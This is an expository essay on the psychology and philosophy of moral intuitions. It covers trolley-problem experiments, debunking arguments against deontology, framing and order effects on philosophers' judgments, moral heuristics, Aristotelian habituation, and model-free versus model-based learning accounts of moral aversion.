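On Mikhail's account, a listener unconsciously analyzes the footbridge story in several steps. She puts the events in order, works out which causes which, and identifies the good and bad effects. Then she assumes that the bystander intends the good outcome and whatever is needed to bring it about, and merely foresees the rest. This gives her a kind of diagram of the act, in which throwing the man off the bridge is a means to saving the five. Finally, she applies rules like those of criminal law, including a ban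 on intentional battery and something like the doctrine of double effect. Any emotion comes afterwards. Mikhail suspects that much of this system is innate, because nobody teaches children double effect. However, children could perhaps work it out from examples of what adults blame and excuse.

If people apply rules without knowing it, they should often fail to state them. In 2006 Fiery Cushman, Liane Young and Hauser tested three principles, using pairs of stories that differed in one respect:

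- Harm caused by an action is worse than harm caused by failing to act.
- Harm intended as a means is worse than harm foreseen as a side effect.
- Harm that involves touching the victim is worse than harm that doesn't.

People's judgments followed all three distinctions. The researchers then asked people who had judged the two stories in a pair differently to explain why. About four in five gave an adequate explanation when the difference was between acting and failing to act. About three in five did when the difference was touch, although some of them were unwilling to defend touch as a good reason. Only about a third could explain the difference between means and side effect. Most of the others said they didn't know or gave a reason that would apply equally to both stories.

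People probably understand some of their moral judgments better than others. Haidt's picture of people struggling to find reasons fits the principle about means fairly well but the principle about actions badly. Even someone who can state the principle about actions may not have used it consciously when making the judgment.

### Muscle power and intention

The doctrine of double effect does not explain the whole gap between the switch and footbridge cases. Hauser's survey included a side track that loops back towards the five, so the trolley will still kill them unless something on the loop stops it. In one version a heavy man stops it, which makes his death a means, and 56% of people approved of pulling the lever. In the other a heavy object stops it and a man is standing in front of the object, so his death is a side effect, and 72% approved. The difference is 16 points, compared with 73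 between the switch and the footbridge. Feltz and May (2017) pooled 101 studies with 24,058 participants and also found that the difference between means and side effects was small overall.

In 2009, Greene's team tested what makes people object to pushing the man. When the bystander pushed him with her hands, 31% of people approved, and about the same share approved when she used a pole. About 60% approved when she pulled a lever that dropped him through a trapdoor. Touch made little difference, but approval was much lower when she used the force of her own muscles, which Greene calls personal force. Personal force had this effect only when the man's death was also a means of saving the others.

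Bago, Kovacs and colleagues (*Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma*, 2022) repeated these experiments with 27,502 people in 45 countries and divided them into three cultural groups. Participants rated how acceptable the act was from 1 to 9. The table gives the results for the trolley stories. A Bayes factor measures how much better one hypothesis predicts the data than another, and the team treated values above 10 as strong evidence.

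| | Eastern | Southern | Western |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop in acceptability with personal force, in points | 0.85 | 1.10 | 0.59 |
| Bayes factor for the combined effect of force and intention | 0.6 | 9.4 | 1.5 × 10¹¹ |
| The same, including people who already knew such dilemmas | 2.9 | 3.1 × 10⁶ | 1.3 × 10³⁰ |

Personal force lowered acceptability in all three groups, and did so again when the story was about a speedboat and drowning swimmers. The evidence that force matters more when the death is a means is overwhelming in Western countries and inconclusive in Eastern ones. This difference may be due to sample size more than culture, because the main analysis of that question had 2,971 Western participants and only 323 Eastern ones. The researchers had expected the effects to be stronger in collectivist cultures but found no strong evidence of this.

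One problem is that the researchers had to exclude 80.6% of their participants from the main analysis. More than half of the original sample already knew about trolley dilemmas, and many others failed attention checks or found the stories confusing. When the researchers included the people who already knew the dilemmas, the effect of personal force was smaller in the Eastern and Southern groups and larger in the Western one, but the evidence for it stayed strong in all three. In the trolley stories, the combined effect of force and intention was at least as large as before.

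The two theories have since moved closer together. Greene now accepts that the alarm must work from something like Mikhail's diagram, since it responds to whether the harm is a means. Mikhail's rules can also explain part of the effect of force, because pushing the man is already a battery before the trolley arrives. Greene and Mikhail still disagree about whether the alarm is a crude device that happens to go off in these circumstances or a piece of moral knowledge. Cushman suggests instead that it is a reluctance people learn through practice.

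### The case for trusting deontological intuitions less

Greene and Peter Singer think that findings like these count against deontological ethics. Singer made the argument in *Ethics and Intuitions* (2005), and Greene in *The Secret Joke of Kant's Soul* (2008). With some tidying, it goes like this:

1. Deontological verdicts in cases like the footbridge come from an automatic emotional response.
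2. This response depends on features such as whether the killer uses his own muscles.
3. These features make no moral difference.
4. A verdict deserves little trust if it depends on features that make no moral difference.
5. So deontological verdicts in these cases deserve little trust.
6. Consequentialist verdicts do not depend on such features.
7. So when the two conflict, people should follow the consequentialist verdict.

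Singer supported the second premise with a story about evolution. For most of human history people could hurt each other only at close range, by hitting, pushing or strangling, so they evolved a strong reaction to that kind of violence but none to railway switches. He argued that it makes no moral difference whether someone is killed by a method available a million years ago or one invented recently. He thought the judgment that five deaths are worse than one seems to come from reason instead.

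Premise 1 now looks weak, because deliberation has so little effect on these verdicts. The argument doesn't need most of that premise, since if muscle power influences a verdict, that is a reason to doubt it however quickly it was reached. Premise 2 has good support from Bago's team, though the effect was only about one point on a nine-point scale. A deontologist could discount the rating by that much and still think it wrong to use a man's body to stop the trolley. Premise 6 is also doubtful, since people's verdicts on the switch can depend on whether they have just read about the footbridge.

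The argument also leaves out much of deontological ethics. Kant's followers condemn lying promises, which involve no violence, and the woman who wouldn't deceive a rich acquaintance to pay for her brother's medicine wasn't reacting to violence either.

### Berker on what the science adds

In *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience* (2009), Selim Berker criticized some of the experiments, but his main objection would stand even if all of them were sound. The argument depends on premise 3, which no experiment could establish. People can find out whether muscle power matters morally only by thinking about cases and principles, as philosophers did before brain scanners existed. Once they have decided that it doesn't matter, they can discount any verdict that depends on it, whichever part of the brain produced the verdict and however long it took.

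Berker also denied that the "personal" features match what deontologists condemn. In an example he took from Frances Kamm, a trolley threatens five people seated on a giant turntable. A bystander can push the turntable to move them out of danger, but it will crush someone standing beside it. The bystander would cause serious harm with her own muscles, yet Kamm, a leading deontologist, thinks the push is permissible.

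Greene replied in *Beyond Point-and-Shoot Morality* (2014). He agreed that science can't produce a moral conclusion without a moral premise, but argued that everybody may already accept the premise and still learn something new from the scientific finding. For example, if researchers discovered that juries punish black defendants more harshly for the same crime, people would already know that race is irrelevant to guilt, but they might well not know that it was affecting verdicts.

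He seems right about this. Philosophers had discussed the footbridge case for three decades, mostly in terms of rights and double effect, before experiments measured how much the use of muscle power affects people's judgments of it. But the persuasive evidence here comes from questionnaires. Berker's title was about neuroscience, and the brain scans still add almost nothing to the argument.

Greene's second argument, which does not depend on spotting an irrelevant feature, is that automatic responses are useful when evolution, culture or personal experience has had a chance to shape them by trial and error. For problems that are new in all three respects, such as climate change, it would take a "cognitive miracle" for them to give good guidance, so people should rely on deliberate reasoning. This advice sounds sensible and is close to what Allman and Woodward say about nurses, whose intuitions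 are good because they keep getting feedback from babies. Greene also thinks that deliberate reasoning favours consequentialism, but this step of the argument is much weaker.

### Kahane on what the dilemmas measure

Guy Kahane thinks that the experiments confuse the content of a verdict with how intuitive it is. The deontological answer is the intuitive one in the footbridge case, but in other cases the consequentialist answer is. Most people feel that they may tell a white lie to spare someone pain, and a strict Kantian who refuses has to resist that feeling. When Kahane and his colleagues scanned people judging both sorts of case, the counterintuitive verdicts were more difficult and produced more activity in a region associated with emotional conflict, whether they were consequentialist or deontological. If that is right, we can learn something from the dilemmas about how people go against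 their intuitions, but very little about consequentialism.

He also doubts that people who approve of pushing the large man are really consequentialists. A consequentialist like Singer cares equally about everyone, including strangers abroad, and gives away much of his income. Kahane's team found that people who approve of pushing are no more inclined than others to this kind of generosity, and tend to score higher on psychopathic traits. Some of them may mind killing less. Willingness to harm one person for the sake of others and impartial concern for everyone therefore seem to be separate attitudes. In a 2019 experiment by Capraro, Everett and Earp, encouraging people to rely on emotion reduced their willingness to harm but did not change their impartial concern.

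Greene and his colleagues, led by Paul Conway, answered in 2018 with a technique that separates caring about the greater number from not minding the harm, either of which could lead someone to approve of the push. It compares ordinary dilemmas with ones in which the benefit is too small to justify the harm. People with psychopathic traits mainly minded the harm less. Others seemed to care about the number of lives, and philosophers who described themselves as consequentialists were readier to approve of sacrifice than other philosophers. These results support using the dilemmas as a rough measure of one part of consequentialism, but approval of the push alone reveals little about a person's reasons.

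Kahane also objects to the idea that reasoning leads away from intuition. A consequentialist has to start from a judgment about what is good or bad, such as that suffering is bad whoever suffers, and she can't derive that judgment from arithmetic. If an evolutionary origin discredits the aversion to pushing, it may discredit her starting point too.

Careful thought does not always favour saving the greater number. Someone who reflects on the footbridge case may decide that nobody should be free to use a stranger's body to stop the trolley. *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2025) reports an experiment in which thinking about the reasons for their choices made people more sensitive to moral norms but no more sensitive to consequences.

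## Bias: verdicts that change with wording and order

A framing effect is a change in judgment that comes from how someone presents a case rather than from its facts. For example, people's verdicts can change depending on whether a sentence counts the survivors or the dead. Philosophers usually include order effects, in which the verdict on one case depends on which case came before it. Few would argue that wording or order matters morally, though philosophers can argue about whether it matters that a killer uses his own muscles.

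### One disease in two wordings

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published the best-known example in 1981. In their scenario, officials expect an unusual disease to kill 600 people and must choose between two programmes. Some participants read about the programmes in terms of lives saved, others in terms of deaths.

| | Lives saved | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Safe programme | 200 people are saved | 400 people die |
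| Risky programme | 1/3 chance of saving all 600, 2/3 chance of saving nobody | 1/3 chance that nobody dies, 2/3 chance that all 600 die |
| Share who chose the safe programme | 72% | 22% |

Both wordings of the safe programme describe the same outcome, because if 200 of the 600 survive, the other 400 die. The risky programme is also the same under both wordings, because saving all 600 means nobody dies, and the chances are the same. On average it saves as many people as the safe one (1/3 × 600 + 2/3 × 0 = 200). A person may reasonably prefer either programme, but should prefer the same one under both wordings. Each person read only one wording, so nobody openly contradicted themselves, but about half would presumably have chosen differently if they had read the other.

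Later studies have mostly found smaller effects than Tversky and Kahneman's, which converts to about 1.2 standard deviations. In *Valence framing effects on moral judgments*, McDonald, Graves and colleagues (2021) pooled 146 experiments with 49,564 participants. In experiments that gave each wording to different people, the average effect was 0.50 standard deviations, which fell to 0.22 after the team corrected for studies that probably went unpublished.

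### Testing professional philosophers

When experiments showed that ordinary people's verdicts depend on wording and order, some philosophers replied that experts would do better. Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* calls this the expertise defence and notes that it is fairly easy to test.

In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) gave pairs of moral cases to professional philosophers, other academics and people outside universities, varying which case came first. Some were trolley cases, some compared doing harm with allowing it, and some compared two people who behave equally badly, such as two drunk drivers, only one of whom kills someone. Order changed the philosophers' verdicts about as much as everyone else's.

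The two researchers then tried to eliminate the effect in *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015). They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, nearly all PhDs, and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Everyone rated pulling the lever in the switch case. Half also rated pushing a man into the trolley's path, and the other half rated dropping him there through a trapdoor. The scale ran from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad), with 4 as neutral.

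| Case | Rating when read first | Rating when read second | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | 3.2 | 4.2 | 0.62 |
| Trapdoor | 4.8 | 4.3 | 0.31 |
| Push | 5.5 | 5.2 | 0.18 |

People rated pulling the lever as slightly good if they read that case first, and slightly bad if they had just read about killing a man by pushing or dropping him. The share who gave pushing the man and pulling the lever the same rating was 24% when the lever case came first and 45% when it came second. Philosophers shifted about as much as other participants, and the study was large enough to detect even a small difference between the groups.

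The researchers told half the participants to think about arguments on both sides and to consider how they would respond to other versions or descriptions of each case. These participants also had to wait 15 seconds before answering. They spent a median of 98 seconds on the first case, compared with 49 for the other participants, but the order of the cases affected their answers just as much.

Participants also answered versions of the disease problem. Among philosophers, 79% chose the risky programme when the outcomes were described as deaths, compared with 32% when they were described as lives saved. Among non-philosophers, the figures were 83% and 43%.

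A fifth of the philosophers said they were experts on trolley problems and double effect, and 40% said they already had stable opinions about them, but the order of the cases affected both groups as much as other philosophers. Among professors who specialized in ethics, the share who rated the two trolley cases the same went from 26% to 56% depending on the order, compared with 42% to 52% among the remaining philosophers. The larger shift among ethicists may be due to chance, since there were only 99 of them and the researchers made many such comparisons.

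An order effect isn't always a mistake. Someone may learn something from the footbridge case that she then applies to the lever case. But she has read both cases by the time a researcher asks her about general principles, so their order should no longer matter. In the 2012 study, philosophers were still more likely to accept the doctrine of double effect if they had read the side-effect cases first (62%) than last (46%). The 2015 study did not reproduce this, with figures of 59% and 62%. There is good evidence that order affects philosophers' verdicts on single cases, but only mixed evidence that it affects the principles they accept.

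David Mandel has defended people's answers to the disease problem. He suggests they read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", and "400 people will die" as "at least 400". The safe programme would then really be better in the first wording. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that experts on framing should know the numbers are meant to be exact, and these experts showed the effect too.

Joachim Horvath and Alex Wiegmann later tested expert ethicists on five biases. The ethicists showed some of them but did slightly better than laypeople in some cases, so training may help a little.

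### Harming and failing to help

Omission bias is the tendency to judge a harmful act worse than an equally harmful failure to act, even when the motives are the same. Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron tested it in 1990 by asking people to imagine a disease that would kill 10 in every 10,000 children. A vaccine would prevent the disease but kill some children itself. Many people would not vaccinate a child even if the vaccine killed far fewer than 10 in every 10,000.

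The vaccine case is a good test because the same child faces both risks and is more likely to survive with the vaccine. In the footbridge case, someone can object that the large man has a right not to die for other people's benefit. That objection doesn't apply to the vaccine, since the child isn't being sacrificed for anyone else.

"Bias" is less clearly the right word in other cases. In the 2012 study, more than half of the philosophers agreed that saving people by killing someone is worse than saving them by letting someone die. They had presumably thought about the distinction and still considered it relevant, so for them it is a principle, whether or not it is correct.

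But how strongly people distinguish between harmful acts and harmful omissions can depend on the order in which they read about them, which nobody defends as a moral principle. Baron and Jonathan Haidt gave people stories in which someone did harm either by acting or by failing to act. Demaree-Cotton (2016), in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, reports that in one comparison, 80% of people who read about the omission first thought the act was worse, compared with 50% of those who read about the act first.

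### Sinnott-Armstrong's argument

Moral intuitionists hold that some moral beliefs are justified without support from any other belief. A person who understands what it is to torture a child for fun can see that it is wrong, they think, and doesn't need an argument. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, one of the philosophers behind the study of psychopathic offenders, used framing effects to attack this view in 2008. In outline, he argued:

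1. If we form a moral intuition in circumstances where such intuitions are unreliable, and we ought to know this, the intuition is not justified unless we can infer it from something else.
2. Moral intuitions are unreliable in circumstances where they are subject to framing effects.
3. They are subject to framing effects in many circumstances.
4. We ought to know this.
5. So in those circumstances, moral intuitions are not justified unless we can infer them from something else.

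The argument is attractive because it doesn't require knowing which moral judgments are true. If a woman would approve of a programme under one wording and reject it under another, one of her verdicts must be wrong.

Sinnott-Armstrong concludes that people need to check their moral intuitions, not that all moral beliefs are unjustified. He extends the argument to moral intuitions in general because people rarely know when a frame is influencing them. He thinks they should assume a large chance of error in any moral intuition until they have some special reason to trust it. An intuitionist can ask where that support would come from, since any other moral intuitions it relied on would need support too.

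### How often the frame decides

Demaree-Cotton grants the first premise but argues that the second is too strong, because few of our beliefs come from perfectly reliable processes, and a process that sometimes fails can still justify the beliefs it produces. Whether a verdict is justified depends on how likely the frame is to determine it.

To estimate this, she compared the percentages who gave a verdict under each frame. In one of Haidt and Baron's stories, a man sells a car and lies to the buyer about a defect. Of the people who first read a version in which the buyer was a stranger, 88% thought it worse to cheat a friend than a stranger, compared with 66% of those who first read the version with a friend. The gap is 22 points, so she estimated that about 22% of people would have judged differently in the other order. Across all the significant effects she collected, an average of 20%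 of verdicts would have changed, which is well below the 45% chance of error that Sinnott-Armstrong had suggested was too high for a belief to be justified.

The estimate may even understate how reliable intuition is. Someone who would answer yes under one frame and no under the other is wrong under only one of them. If the frames are equally common, a 20% chance that the frame decides the verdict means only a 10% chance that the frame makes it wrong. However, the 80% measures consistency, which is necessary for reliability but not enough, because a verdict can stay the same under every frame and still be mistaken.

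McDonald and colleagues, including Sinnott-Armstrong, object that a difference between two groups doesn't reveal how many individuals would change their minds. If approval is 90% in one group and 70% in the other, the change in framing might switch 20 people in every 100 from yes to no. Or it might switch 25 from yes to no and 5 from no to yes, changing 30 verdicts in all. Researchers can distinguish these possibilities only by giving the same people both versions. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021) did this for four types of framing in *Moral framing effects within subjects* and concluded that their results strengthened the case against the reliability of some moral judgments. A frame may also weaken a conviction without reversing it, as Andow (2016) points out in *Reliable but not home free?*, and counting changed verdicts misses this.

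Several frames may also affect a verdict at once. If three frames worked independently and each left 80% of verdicts unchanged, together they would leave only about half unchanged (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.51). Demaree-Cotton recognized this possibility but knew of no research on how such frames combine.

A 2021 review of 53 articles on dilemmas like the trolley cases found 36 situational factors that affect people's verdicts, with an average effect of 0.36 standard deviations once outliers were removed. The review counted any feature of the situation that changes verdicts without changing which option is the consequentialist one. These include the order of the cases and the use of a foreign language, but also how severe the harm is, whether it is intended, and how the person judging is related to the victims. Many people would call those last three morally relevant. The review also found signs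 of publication bias, and most of the articles reported effects only for some types of dilemma. The figure of 36 therefore doesn't measure how many biases there are or how often people's ordinary moral judgments go wrong.

Most of the evidence comes from dilemmas that philosophers designed to be difficult. Demaree-Cotton notes that, outside morality, framing has less effect on strongly held attitudes. It is hard to imagine a wording that would make many people approve of torturing a child. Sinnott-Armstrong has a good case against relying on an isolated verdict about a case like the switch, where reading another story first can move the average rating from good to bad, but he goes well beyond the evidence when he extends his argument to moral intuitions in general.

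### When a short cut is a mistake

Framing effects are mistakes because nobody thinks wording should change a moral verdict. It is harder to say when a moral rule of thumb, or heuristic, is a mistake. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Moral Heuristics* (2005) that people rely on simple moral rules that usually work well but go wrong in situations they don't normally cover. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer, who is more favourable to such rules, argues that when people can't know all the possible outcomes or their probabilities, a rule that ignores most of the information can do better than calculation.

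Gigerenzer's favourite evidence comes from finance. Victor DeMiguel, Lorenzo Garlappi and Raman Uppal (2009) compared 14 mathematical methods of choosing investments with dividing the money equally. None was consistently better than equal division, because the methods relied on estimates from past prices, and errors in those estimates outweighed the gains from calculation.

An air bag experiment that Sunstein discusses shows how the two views differ. Jonathan Koehler and Andrew Gershoff asked people to choose between two cars. With air bag A, a driver in a serious crash had a 2% chance of dying. With air bag B, the chance was 1%, plus a 0.01% chance that the air bag itself would kill the driver. In 10,000 serious crashes, 200 drivers would die with A and 101 with B. Most people chose A. When the extra risk didn't come from the air bag, people chose the option with the lower total risk, so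 they had understood the numbers.

Sunstein sees this as a heuristic applied where it doesn't fit. People are especially angry when someone who is supposed to protect them harms them, and this anger is useful for dealing with bodyguards and babysitters. But an air bag can't betray anyone, and avoiding it results in 99 more deaths.

Someone who follows Gigerenzer would ask how a real buyer could know these percentages. The experimenters stated them as facts, but the buyer of a new device has only the manufacturer's tests. An air bag that has killed a driver may have a fault that nobody yet understands. Anyone can apply the rule "Avoid safety devices that have killed their users" after reading one news report.

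Air bag B is the worse choice only if it kills more than 100 drivers in 10,000 crashes, a hundred times the stated figure. The rule therefore makes sense only if the figure could be that far off. A buyer might suspect that of a new device, but not of one with many years of crash records. Sunstein is right about the choice in the experiment, but Gigerenzer has a point about buyers who have little reason to trust the figures.

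This comparison of rules works only because everyone agrees what the air bag is for. Sunstein also suspects that a rule against actively causing death misfires in some cases, but people disagree about how to measure that rule's success. Refusing to push the man off the footbridge is an error if preventing deaths is all that matters, but a deontologist would say the rule had worked. Gigerenzer has the same difficulty, because saying that a simple rule can do better than calculation requires a standard for judging them.

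### Holding both intuitions at once

Knobe (2025), in *Priming Effects Are Fake, but Framing Effects Are Real*, suggests that framing effects come from stable intuitions that conflict. Many researchers had taken these effects as a sign that moral judgments are unstable and that almost anything can change them. When Knobe thinks about the disease problem, he has three intuitions: that the safe programme is right in the first wording, that the risky one is right in the second, and that the right answer can't differ between them. He has all three at the same time, though they can't all be true. He compares this to a visual illusion, which persists even when we know it is one.

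*Conflicting Intuitions* (Knobe, 2026) applies the idea to long-standing philosophical disputes. Knobe thinks that when half the people in a study say yes and half say no, most of them have both intuitions and have to choose one to answer the questionnaire. On this view, the split doesn't show that the two groups have different intuitions.

Some of Vilius Dranseika's best evidence comes from a puzzle about a boat. Its owner gradually replaces every plank, and someone later builds a second boat from the old planks. People disagree when they have to say which boat is the original. But when Dranseika let them answer that it makes sense to call both boats the original, most of them did.

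For the trolley cases, Knobe relies mostly on theories such as Greene's, in which both processes operate in the same person. The hesitation that Białek and De Neys measured also fits these theories, but it isn't direct evidence of two intuitions. Knobe calls the overall evidence moderate. He also limits his claim to questions on which philosophers have long disagreed, so it doesn't imply that people have mixed intuitions about torturing children.

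If Knobe is right, a philosopher who learns that most people disagree with her about the footbridge has less reason to worry, because they may share both of her intuitions and have settled the conflict between them differently after a few seconds' thought. His account is less help against Sinnott-Armstrong, because two stable intuitions that contradict each other can't both be true. But people who see the conflict can compare the two wordings and decide which intuition to give up, or whether the problem gives them any reason to prefer one programme.

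The comparison with visual illusions fits the philosophers less well. Someone who knows that two lines are the same length still sees one as longer, but when asked, she will say they are equal. The philosophers who claimed expertise on framing effects could have corrected their answers in the same way, but the wording influenced them as much as it did the others.

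## Habit: learning not to harm through practice

Studying framing effects did not protect philosophers from them. In *The Nicomachean Ethics* (about 350 BC), Aristotle compared people who theorize about virtue without practicing it to patients who listen attentively to their doctor but do nothing they are told.

Aristotle thought people acquire moral virtues by habit. Nobody can train a stone to rise by throwing it up ten thousand times, because falling is its nature. Human nature allows people to become just or unjust but doesn't make them either. Just as builders learn to build by building, "we become just by doing just acts". Practice can also make people worse, as when someone becomes a coward by repeatedly running away from danger. Aristotle therefore thought early training makes "all the difference".

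This seems circular, because if only people who are already just can do just acts, nobody can become just by doing them. Aristotle replied that a child who doesn't know grammar can still write a grammatical sentence by luck, or because someone told her what to write. Likewise, a person who isn't just can do a just act. To act as a just person does, someone must know what she is doing, choose the act for its own sake, and act from a firm character (which some psychologists doubt that many people have). A boy who shares his sweets because his father is watching does a just act, but not for its own sake.

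The answer removes the contradiction but doesn't explain how practice changes the boy's motive. He could share under his father's supervision for years and learn only to share when his father is present.

### Learning to enjoy just acts

Myles Burnyeat argues in *Aristotle on Learning to Be Good* (1980) that practice gives a boy knowledge as well as habits. Aristotle distinguished knowing "the that", for example that sharing is just, from knowing "the because", or why it is just. The boy first believes that sharing is just because he trusts his parents, who tell him so. By sharing, he comes to enjoy it, and by enjoying it he learns for himself that they were right. Lectures on ethics can later explain why, but only to someone who already sees that such acts are good. On Burnyeat's reading, no list of rules could replace this practice, because the boy learns a general attitude from many particular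 cases, and rules don't capture that attitude.

But a boy who wants all the sweets won't enjoy giving half of them away at first. If he has to value sharing before he can enjoy it for its own sake, that enjoyment can't have taught him to value it. Some virtuous acts, such as owning up to a serious fault, stay unpleasant. Aristotle asked only that a brave man face terrible things with delight "or at least" without pain. He also thought that most people avoid wrongdoing because they fear punishment, so pain may do much of the early teaching. Burnyeat's account is most convincing for acts like sharing, where another child's pleasure can give a beginner some idea of what is good about the act.

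### When habits conflict

Suppose the boy grows up to be both honest and loyal, and a friend asks him to confirm a false alibi. John Dewey, in *Human Nature and Conduct* (1922), held that people start to deliberate at moments like this, when one habit blocks another or an impulse gets in the way. He called deliberation a "dramatic rehearsal" in the imagination. The young man pictures himself lying to the police, then his friend's relief, the police's next question, and the innocent person they might arrest instead. Because he has only imagined the lie, he can still decide not to tell it. He chooses when he imagines a course of action that none of his other habits or impulses still holds back.

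Dewey agreed with Hume that only another motive can stop an impulse, but he thought that motive could be a habit, such as pausing to look around. He saw reason as a set of such habits, which people acquire slowly and have to keep working on. In his view, a choice is unreasonable when one exciting prospect crowds out every other thought, and reasonable when the person has considered each of the competing habits and impulses. He therefore proposed countering a dangerous passion with other passions. Sympathy can check hatred, and curiosity and caution can keep sympathy from turning into meddling.

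Worryingly, this account implies that a bad habit may never prompt deliberation if nothing opposes it. Dewey compared habits to blinders, which keep the mind on the road ahead, and warned that complete routine shuts out thought. Dario Cecchini, in *Sensitive to Reasons* (2022), makes the related claim that people are more likely to stop and reason when an intuition feels weak. This would work well if mistaken intuitions felt weaker than correct ones, but Cecchini accepts that there is too little evidence that they do.

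In *Intelligent Virtue* (2011), the philosopher Julia Annas develops Aristotle's comparison between virtue and skill, and she separates skill from routine. A man who drives to the office every day may find himself there on a Saturday when he meant to go to the shops. A good pianist's fingers also move without conscious direction, but she adjusts to the other players and keeps trying to improve. Annas thinks virtue is like the pianist's skill. An honest woman doesn't blurt out every truth she knows, and she keeps learning what honesty requires. Annas also expects a virtuous person to be able to explain why her acts are right. This may be asking too much, since even the experienced nurse with the premature baby might not have been able to do so.

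### Learning with and without a model

The driver who ends up at the office resembles a model-free learner, a simple kind of learner in reinforcement learning, the study of how animals and machines learn from reward and punishment. A model-free learner gives each act a value based on past rewards and punishments, without representing its consequences. A model-based learner works out what each act is likely to lead to and picks the one with the best expected result.

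Joshua Greene, in *The Rat-a-gorical Imperative* (2017), illustrates the difference between model-free and model-based learning with a rat in a maze. A model-free rat that once found cheese after turning right out of a red room feels an urge to turn right there again, without knowing that cheese lies ahead. Reaching the red room then becomes rewarding, so the rat also learns to turn left in the blue room that leads to it. With enough of these urges, it can run the whole maze. A model-based rat has a mental map, so if a passage is blocked it can work out another route, while the model-free rat may have to start learning again. But using a map takes memory and effort, and each step of a plan adds a chance of error.

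A standard rule for model-free learning is

V ← V + α(r − V)

where V is the current value of an act, r is the outcome that has just followed it, and α is a learning rate between 0 and 1. The arrow means that the result on the right replaces the old value of V. The quantity r − V, called the prediction error, is the gap between what happened and what the learner expected.

Suppose a girl starts with no feelings about hitting her brother, so V = 0. Her parents punish her the first three times she does it, and each punishment counts as −1. Then her brother takes up boxing, puts on thick padding and asks her to hit him, and nothing bad happens. With α = 0.5, V changes as follows.

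| What follows the blow | r | r − V | New value of V |
|---|---|---|---|
| First punishment | −1 | −1 | −0.5 |
| Second punishment | −1 | −0.5 | −0.75 |
| Third punishment | −1 | −0.25 | −0.875 |
| Nothing bad (padding) | 0 | +0.875 | −0.4375 |

Each punishment moves the value halfway to −1, so each changes it less than the one before. After one harmless blow, hitting still feels nearly half as bad as a punishment. A girl using model-based learning would revise the value before throwing a punch, because she understands what padding does. With a learning rate of 0.1, the three punishments would bring V only to −0.271, and the harmless blow would leave it at about −0.244. A lower learning rate makes her less easily misled by a single fluke but slower to notice a real change.

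The model-free girl may never revise the value she gives to hitting. She learns only from what she does, so if −0.875 is enough to stop her hitting anyone, she won't find out that hitting has become harmless.

Something similar happens with rewards. Greene quotes Cushman's description of an experiment in which hungry rats learn to press a lever for food. The experimenters take a rat out, feed it until it is full, and put it straight back. In some conditions, it starts pressing again even though it no longer wants the food.

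### Why harmless violence feels wrong

Two 2013 papers, Cushman's *Action, Outcome, and Value* and the neuroscientist Molly Crockett's *Models of Morality*, independently applied this distinction to moral judgment. They proposed that people can dislike a harmful act in itself because of what has followed similar acts. Hitting people usually leads to cries, anger and punishment, so hitting acquires a negative value. When Cushman's volunteers hit a man's false shin with a hammer, they knew the blow was harmless, but this knowledge was part of their model of the situation and did not erase the negative value they had learned for hitting.

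The same idea would explain the footbridge case, since in most people's experience pushing someone has led to bad outcomes and pulling a lever hasn't. Model-based thinking about the number of deaths then conflicts with a model-free reluctance to push. Greene once suggested that an innate alarm produced this reluctance, but he writes that Cushman and Crockett have increasingly convinced him that it is mainly learned.

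Their proposal explains well why people still feel discomfort when they know nobody will be hurt. It explains less easily why they feel it about acts they have never performed. Hardly anyone has learned not to shoot people by shooting them and being punished for it, so the negative value has to spread from similar acts or come from watching and listening to others. But someone who avoids an act because she has heard what it does to people is already using a simple model of its consequences.

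Model-based choice is also only loosely linked to consequentialism. A burglar plans by working out consequences, and a woman who thinks that lying is always wrong may plan just as carefully to avoid having to lie. Not all intuitions are model-free, either. Greene points out that rats use mental maps without conscious reasoning, and that people may rely on an unconscious model when they produce a new sentence. He thinks such intuitions would still be hard to change on the spot, because conscious thought can't access the models behind them.

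A learned value also leaves out part of what people mean by "wrong". Nichols distinguishes between thinking that people shouldn't do something and thinking that one is required to stop them. The girl's dislike of hitting could stop her from hitting without giving her any reason to step in when her cousin hits him.

### Shocks for oneself and for a stranger

Crockett later helped test whether people rely more on model-free learning when their choices could hurt someone else. *Model-free decision making is prioritized when learning to avoid harming others* (Lockwood, Klein-Flügge and colleagues, 2020) analysed the choices of 36 adults. Each had waved to a stranger from the other side of a door, and both wore gloves to hide their age and sex. Each participant then made 272 choices, half of which could lead to electric shocks for themselves and half for the stranger.

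On each trial, the participant chose between two abstract pictures. One picture usually led to a blue zone and the other to a yellow zone, but each led to the opposite zone about 30% of the time. In the zone, the participant chose between two more pictures and saw whether the choice had resulted in a shock. The chance of a shock from each of these second pictures kept changing, so participants had to keep learning. The researchers delivered a tenth of these shocks at the end of the session.

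The unusual transitions make it possible to tell the two strategies apart. Suppose a woman chooses the picture that usually leads to blue, but this time she lands in yellow and gets a shock. A model-free learner would avoid that picture next time, because pain followed it. A model-based learner would choose it again, because yellow now looks dangerous and the other picture usually leads there. The table shows each learner's first choice on the next trial.

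| Last transition | Last outcome | Model-free learner | Model-based learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | Shock | Switches | Switches |
| Usual | No shock | Repeats | Repeats |
| Unusual | Shock | Switches | Repeats |
| Unusual | No shock | Repeats | Switches |

People used a mixture of both strategies. To measure the mixture, Lockwood and colleagues fitted a model with a weight, ω, which is 0 for someone who is purely model-free and 1 for someone who is purely model-based. In models of this kind, the value that guides the first choice is roughly

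ω × (model-based value) + (1 − ω) × (model-free value)

The average ω was 0.55 when people chose for themselves and 0.45 when they chose for the stranger. Suppose a picture has a model-based value of −0.2 but a model-free value of −0.8 because it has just led to a shock. Its combined value would be −0.47 if the shocks were for oneself and −0.53 if they were for the stranger. The difference in ω was statistically significant (p = 0.02) but modest, at 0.40 standard deviations, and 36 people is a small sample.

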